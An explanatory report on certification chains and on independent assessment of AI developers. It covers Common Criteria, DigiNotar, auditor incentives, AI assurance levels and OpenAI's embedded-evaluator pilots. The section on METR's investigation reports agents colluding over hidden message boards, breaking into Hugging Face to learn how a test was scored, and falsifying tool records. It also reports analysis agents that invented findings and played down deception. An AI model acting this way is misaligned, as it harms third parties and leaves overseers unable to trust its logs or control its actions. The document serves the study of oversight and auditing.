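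Authors might also look for a lenient reviewer. The conference would choose the institution for each confidential review, but authors could ask for another if, for example, the law prevented them from sending data to a particular country. To discourage authors from seeking leniency, the conference panel would check a sample of each institution's decisions and publish how consistent they were. But the pilot would include at most five papers a year, so it would take a long time to tell a lenient institution from one that had received better papers.

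A company can avoid all of this by publishing its safety claims on its own website, where most of them already appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but a company can release a model without peer review. The tiers would affect many more claims if regulators and customers applied them to companies' own safety reports.

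## How certificates and chains of trust work

Government agencies and companies can't examine the inside of every firewall or smart card they buy, so many rely on a certificate, a statement by an authority that a product, organisation or result meets a stated requirement. The certificate depends on a chain of trust, in which each party vouches for the next. Issuers have certified security products this way for decades, so there is much evidence about how well it works.

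### From a standard to a buyer

Common Criteria is the main international framework for certifying the security of IT products. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, describes the evaluation process in the review *SoK*. For example, a company that wants to sell a firewall to a government writes a Security Target, which defines the part of the product being evaluated and the security requirements that part meets. In the United States, the company must take these requirements from a standard template for firewalls. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the company also produces the evidence that the product meets them.

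The company then hires an accredited private laboratory. The laboratory sets up the firewall by following the company's instructions, tests it and looks for vulnerabilities. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise. The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Link | What the party asserts | What this leaves open |
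|---|---|---|
| A standards body writes the requirements | Products that meet them are secure enough for a stated use | Attacks that nobody had thought of |
| An accreditor approves the laboratory | It has competent staff and sound procedures | Whether it did a particular job well |
| The laboratory tests the product | This version, with these settings, passed these tests | Other versions, other settings, and anything outside the Security Target |
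| A certification body issues the certificate | The laboratory's work was adequate when the body reviewed it | Mistakes that do not show in the laboratory's report |
| A buyer relies on the certificate | Its own product and settings match the certified ones | Whether they will still match after the next update |

What a certificate covers depends largely on what the company puts in the Security Target. Patel notes that a certificate may leave out a product's most-used features. A company can also assign a security function to the product's surroundings, for example by assuming that the customer's own directory will check passwords. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera. Under the assumptions in its certification report, attackers could not connect a device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network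 connection.

Buyers can find such assumptions because the Security Target and a summary report are public, but the laboratory's detailed report is not. Janovsky and colleagues point out that laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the work. Even the full record can leave room for doubt. In a test Patel describes, a device should reject a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows that the connection closed, but not why, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

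### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the standard, the accreditation, the laboratory's test and the certification decision each have a 0.95 probability of being sound. If failures are independent, the probability that all four are sound is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

A fifth link of the same quality would reduce this to 0.77. These figures are not the probability that the product is secure, because a product may be secure even if the laboratory was careless, and a sound chain covers only the certified version and settings.

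Failures may not be independent, because a lenient accreditor will probably approve careless laboratories. The chain would be sound with probability 0.95 if all four links always failed together, and 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.80, if no two ever did. Independent failures give about 0.81, which is close to the worst case. The 0.95 assumed for each link is an illustration, and a real link could be much better or worse.

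The calculation changes when a buyer accepts certificates from many issuers and any of them can vouch for anyone. A fraudster then needs only one bad issuer. With 100 issuers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one has failed is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The true figure could be from 0.1% to 10%, depending on how the failures overlap. Adding issuers therefore weakens this system, while a published result becomes stronger with more independent checkers.

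Outsiders can make up for some of this weakness if they can inspect the links. If they catch 80% of the failures in the four-link chain, each link's chance of an undetected failure falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that the whole chain has none rises from 81% to 96%.

### Flaws that laboratories caught

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. An accreditor called NVLAP approves laboratories to test the modules, and a validation programme reviews the test results. According to NIST, the programme has validated more than 5,000 modules.

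The laboratories have found many flaws before products reached government buyers. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. About a quarter of 332 algorithm implementations had security flaws. NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011) reports flaws in 61% of modules, which the companies corrected during testing. NIST's *CAVP handout* reports flaws in 8% of algorithm implementations.

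These percentages are the best evidence that certification improves products. NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That probably overstates the programme's effect, because some companies may have relied on the laboratory to find bugs they would otherwise have looked for themselves. The percentages also combine minor flaws with serious ones, but testing prevented real harm even if only a small share of the flaws were serious. The percentages don't show how many flaws the laboratories missed.

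### Flaws in certified Infineon chips

Outsiders have found some of the missed flaws. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a weakness in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. This would cost about $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, a common length, and $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key.

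Vulnerable devices had held certificates under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria since at least 2012. Their Common Criteria certificates were at EAL5+, on a scale of evaluation assurance levels from 1 to 7. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by generating a large number of keys on smart cards and studying their statistical properties, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. They then released tools that let anyone test a public key for the weakness, so owners no longer had to rely on the certificate or on Infineon.

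In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's software, this time in its implementation of a signature method called ECDSA. The time one calculation took depended on secret numbers. Roche could recover a secret key by opening a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to accounts, and measuring its electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need the device and specialised equipment, so the risk to most users was low. But Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

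If each of these 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was only 1.7%. More likely, the evaluators had almost no chance of finding it, or they all missed it for the same reason. They may have used similar methods, and evaluators of a smart card often rely on the existing certificate for its chip, so 80 certificates can represent far fewer than 80 separate checks.

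This dependence between certificates also makes it harder to find out who is at risk. In June 2017, an Austrian organisation warned other EU countries about the RSA flaw and named two affected products. Janovsky and colleagues traced those products to two certified chips, and the chips to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's national identity card wasn't among them, because it used a different chip with the same faulty software library. The Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. A public list of the software in each certified product would have made the connection much easier to find.

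### Whether stricter certificates go with safer products

Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and matched them to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, since many vulnerabilities never enter the database. The database contained so few smart card vulnerabilities that the researchers left smart cards out of their main analysis. However, some of the matched vulnerabilities were in parts of a product that its certificate did not cover.

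Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a rank correlation of −0.28), but not clearly fewer of them. Six of the nine individual requirements that Janovsky and colleagues examined, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, were also associated with lower severity, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35. This relationship seems modest, although the researchers call it strong. Squaring the correlations suggests that the strictness of a requirement accounts for about 6% to 12% of the variation in severity ranks.

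This is encouraging but weak evidence for certification. Stricter evaluation may prevent serious flaws, or companies that already write code carefully may be more willing to pay for it. High-level certificates are also more common for some types of product than others. The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Who pays the auditor

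The company whose product needs a certificate usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this kind of arrangement can matter. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The regulator certified the auditors, limited how many plants each team could take on, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

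Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- *Payment.* A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
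- *Rechecks.* Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Bonuses.* In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

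The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting auditors who were more honest. The plants also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the cost of a proper audit, and some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Changing who paid, without raising the fee or checking the work, might have achieved much less. The regulator could also close plants or cut off their electricity, which gave them a reason to respond to honest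 reports. The results may not carry over to software laboratories, whose errors are harder to measure. But they show that accrediting auditors and threatening to strike them off may not be enough to keep them honest.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar central fund for AI. Companies would pay in about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. This would copy two parts of the Gujarat reform, but the proposal omits random rechecks and bonuses for accuracy. The fund could add rechecks by paying a different team to repeat a random sample of each assessor's tests.

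Koivula and Tlaie also point to a case where industry funding worked. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An association that insures what it inspects loses money when it overlooks a fault, so it has less reason to be lenient than an auditor who only collects a fee.

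### DigiNotar and public certificate logs

The web has its own system of certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to that web address. The browser checks the authority's digital signature. Browsers trust many authorities, and nearly all of them can issue certificates for any address, so a single bad authority can endanger everyone.

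In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 IP addresses, almost all in Iran. Most browsers gave no warning because the signatures were valid.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed some and did not tell the public. The attack became public in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome contained a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt in September.

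Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log operator returns a signed promise to include it, usually within a day. Chrome has required such promises for all new certificates since 2018, and Apple's Safari has a similar rule. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

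Nobody has to trust the log operators completely, because each log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains. Changing or deleting any certificate would change this final hash. To prove that a log contains a particular certificate, the operator only has to supply the other hashes needed to recompute the final hash from it. For a log with a billion entries, that takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

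In 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it as a test. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google quickly found others in the logs, and the total rose to more than 2,600. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's authorities.

A log does not prevent false certificates, and it helps only if somebody checks it. Google has staff to check, but the owner of a small website may not. AI certifiers could use similar logs to record the model version, scope and date of every certificate. A log of successful certifications would omit failed evaluations, so certifiers would also have to record each evaluation when it starts.

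### Reproducible software builds

Companies also sign software updates, and sometimes sign one without knowing that someone has tampered with it. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had added malicious code to updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The attackers had inserted it while SolarWinds's servers were turning the program's human-readable source code into the version that computers run. SolarWinds then signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

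Reproducible builds let others check this step. Without them, building the same source code twice can give slightly different files, because the tools insert the current time or process files in a different order. Developers remove these differences and specify the exact tools to use. Anyone can then build the program from its source and compare its hash with the official version's. If the hashes match, everything in the official version came from the source code and the build tools.

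Volunteers have made most of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, reproducible, which means anyone can rebuild them from source and get identical files. Rebuilding checks only that a program matches its source, so people still have to examine the source itself. In 2024, a developer on the XZ Utils compression tool hid malicious code in the source files he released. Rebuilding the program from those files would have reproduced the malicious code exactly. An engineer noticed the problem only because logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual.

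### Revocation and expiry

An issuer also needs a way to withdraw a certificate that turns out to be wrong. On the web, an authority can add it to a list of revoked certificates, but browsers have often accepted a certificate when they could not reach the list, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have blocked access to thousands of sites. An attacker who controls the network can exploit this by blocking the request for the list, so that the browser accepts a revoked certificate. Authorities and browser makers have agreed to shorten the life of certificates so that bad ones expire sooner. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029.

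Product certificates usually last for years, and buyers may not learn why one ended early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn. Only two of the products had a known vulnerability. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certification bodies publish why they end a certificate, and perhaps offer an automatic service for checking whether one is still valid.

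A product certificate covers a specific version, so when a company fixes a flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version. The buyer may have to choose between the certified product and the safer one. Common Criteria lets companies make minor changes without a full new evaluation, but this does not always make repairs fast. Janovsky and colleagues found one update that fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified. In other updates, the company argued that a vulnerability was outside the scope of the certificate and gave its reasons only in a confidential report.

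AI systems change much more often than smart cards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

### AI certificates in 2026

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. It covers the policies and procedures an organisation uses to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own work, but it does not certify a model. Anthropic is among the certified companies and announced its certification in January 2025.

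The certifier in this chain examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. No testing laboratory is involved. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. IEC (2025) says certifiers can use it to demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, and ISO adds that accreditors can use it to assess them. BSI's *Information technology artificial intelligence requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) describes this as a new certification market that needs specific rules on auditors' competence.

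A certificate of this kind covers a company's procedures and is not evidence about a model's behaviour, though a buyer could easily mistake it for that. A company with good procedures can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak, and a model from a company without a certificate may be safe.

| What the issuer certifies | Example | What a buyer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
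| A management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has procedures for managing AI risks, and staff appeared to follow them | How any particular model performs |
| A product | Common Criteria certificate for a firewall | One version met stated requirements with certain settings | How later versions and untested features perform |
| A score | ARC Prize's "verified" results | An outside body ran the test and obtained this number | Whether the number predicts performance elsewhere |

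Other AI certificates come closer to certifying a product. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It combines a review of an agent's safeguards with technical tests for problems such as jailbreaks, data leaks and invented answers, which testers repeat while the certificate is valid. As with the early boiler inspectors, an insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to test carefully. But it also has a reason to make certification easy enough to attract customers. HITRUST, which certifies information security in health care and other industries, also certifies the security of deployed AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register that includes companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about their AI controls.

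Outsiders can usually confirm that a certificate exists and see a short description of its scope. They can also read the requirements, although ISO charges for its standards. The evidence is much harder to obtain. Certifiers do not normally publish management audits, and buyers generally get detailed test results only on request and may have to promise confidentiality. Most outsiders therefore can't tell how many attacks the testers tried, which model version they tested or how they graded the answers.

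Some lawmakers and companies want to go further and have independent verification organisations certify AI models against specific claims or requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A certifier of AI models could repeat this mistake by carefully testing a chatbot's answers but not the tools customers give it to send emails or make payments.

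## Independent assessors with access to AI companies

An independent assessor is a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or examines its evidence. An assessor allowed into the developer's offices may see the test results behind a certificate, which buyers usually can't see, and much more. When a model is unreleased, or an experiment is too dangerous or expensive to repeat, the assessor's findings may be the only outside evidence the public has. How far readers can rely on an assessor depends on what it did, what it could see and what it was free to publish.

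### Checking the developer's work or testing the claim afresh

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three functions that assessors can serve:

- *Confirmation.* The assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the method, or reviewing the whole argument from the test results to the safety conclusion.
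- *Robustness.* The assessor tests the same claim with methods of its own choosing, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards.
- *Supplementation.* The assessor does work for which the developer lacks the expertise or the staff.

Confirmation resembles reproduction, and robustness testing resembles replication. Supplementation may produce useful results, but it does not check a claim the developer has already made.

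According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who rerun tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This saves money, but it can miss a broken test that puts a dangerous model well below the threshold. In a method review, the reviewer might catch that error by asking, for example, whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. However, a method review cannot catch mistakes that arise while the test is running.

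OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a method review for the launch of gpt-oss, the downloadable models whose coding scores Mavrin reproduced. OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to find out whether a criminal could train it further to the "High" level of biological or hacking capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review it instead.

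Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the assessors records of the test runs and details of the training, and the assessors made recommendations. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

The review improved the experiment, but the assessors could not tell whether a more determined attempt would have produced a more dangerous model. Anyone with enough computing power can now make that attempt, because gpt-oss is public.

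Outside groups ran their own tests of GPT-5 for hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that refused no requests, and to score how much it would help a novice. These scores are informed guesses, since no novices took part.

### What each kind of access can establish

Most outsiders can only send a model questions and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too little for a serious audit. With the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), an assessor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, as attackers of image classifiers do, instead of relying on trial and error. The assessor can also examine the model's internals, or train it further to see whether a suppressed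 ability comes back. Casper and colleagues add that documents, code and the developer's own test results help assessors decide where to look.

| Access | What an assessor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | Whether it fails under the attacks the assessor tries | Whether better attacks would work |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around them | How hard it is to get around them |
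| Logs, including the model's reasoning | Whether it cheated, refused or suspected a test | What happened in runs the developer did not hand over |
| Weights | Whether stronger attacks or further training bring out dangerous behaviour | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and code | How the company tested the model and justified its decision | Whether the documents are complete and staff followed them |
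| Conversations with staff | Which tests the company dropped, and what worried the people who ran them | What staff do not know or are afraid to mention |

An assessor also needs some control over which records it sees. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 logs show serious misconduct. An assessor who draws 300 logs at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that shows misconduct. If the company chooses the 300, the assessor can't calculate that chance.

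### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report often can't tell how much of it relies on unverified claims from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors indicate this using one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all of the most advanced AI |
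| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about something important | Not yet feasible |

To reach the top level, an auditor would have to rule out possibilities such as the company having shown it a different model from the one in use or withheld the worst logs. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technical research and new ways of organising audits, and they want the leading companies to start trying them.

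They also want auditors to look beyond individual products, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. The Hugging Face incident supports this view because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. A check made only before each release would have missed that model.

The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work and could gain from more demand for it. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, although the authors are open about how far current audits fall short of the higher levels.

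### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR then called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

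*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators did and could not do. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

The assessors agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part in the incident, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the role of the hacking benchmark. The agreement excluded several of METR's other questions, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. It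 also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI set the period that the investigators studied, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore studied only part of what happened.

#### What the investigators could see

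On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts (logs of individual agents), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. In all, they had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

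The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had sent them. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check for accidental gaps, but it would not have revealed a deliberate deletion from both the board and the transcripts, since OpenAI had supplied both. The investigators saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but had to take OpenAI's word that there was none.

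Some of the agents had falsified records of what a tool returned, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. Evaluators who inspect logs normally assume that the record is accurate, which was not always true here.

The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

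#### Using one suspect to investigate the others

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one played down an action that was plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but their agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

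The assessors' main counts are easier to trust than their descriptions of the agents' motives, because a simple search can find every agent that used the board. Judging why an agent acted takes close reading, and the AI system that did most of that reading had shown bias.

#### Who paid, and what the public can check

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for the company's models, ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their leaderboard.

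OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state on the report's first page that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. A reader who trusts METR therefore doesn't also have to trust OpenAI about the redactions.

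Outsiders can't read the transcripts or repeat the analysis, so they can do little more than compare the published accounts. Hugging Face's own published timeline agrees with the transcripts about when the company shut the agents out. OpenAI also published a report, but it drew partly on the METR investigation, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about how independent *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow, while another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. A third objected to calling the report independent because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time.

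The complaints about scope are accurate, and Wijk and colleagues list most of the same limits. The third complaint goes too far if it means that the findings are worthless, since the report contains much that is embarrassing to OpenAI. But Wijk and colleagues admit to the pressure it describes. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they still stand by their conclusions.

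### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. This removes one reason to be lenient, but an assessor that wants to work on the next model still needs the company's goodwill. In the Gujarat experiment, the reformed system also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, whereas AI developers still choose their assessors.

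Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

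Publication rights have been at least as contentious as money. In 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which required them to get its written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An assessor bound by these terms might be unable to report a bad result or explain why it couldn't. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and others have published their findings after such reviews.

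An assessor can also give up publication rights in exchange for access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

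OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. This time the assessors had no right to say what OpenAI had removed. The assessors had seen more of the company's code than the Hugging Face investigators had, but the public learned much less about the evidence.

Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum. METR took part in both of OpenAI's summer reviews, which overlapped. With so few assessors, it is harder to replace one that becomes too close to a company, and there may be nobody else to check its work.

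### From a pledge to a pilot

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both companies had pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company, and to give them the same access as employees.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

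About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which he said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI gave this reason only verbally and without details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.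 Wang warned that the dismissals would make other staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. It declined to discuss the details of individual cases and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

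Outsiders can't tell which account is right because neither side has published evidence that would settle it. A company needs to punish leaks, and a dismissed employee may not know everything an investigation found. But a vague explanation can frighten staff even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR were unacceptable may decide it is safest to tell assessors very little.

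#### The four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The assessors and the press have reported some limits on their work.

| Assessor | Task | A reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property |
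| Goodfire | Examine models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of alignment | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, are due to start a six-week assessment in early December. They will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected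 tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI's redactions significantly affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

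This arrangement is better than a contract with secret terms, because readers will at least know which records OpenAI refused to show. The ban on results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because such a model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident and outsiders cannot test one themselves.

#### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism of the whole programme, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over what assessors examine and whom they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

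Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, reposted by HeadTopics) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance.

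OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves credit for starting, but that it has not kept Altman's promise.

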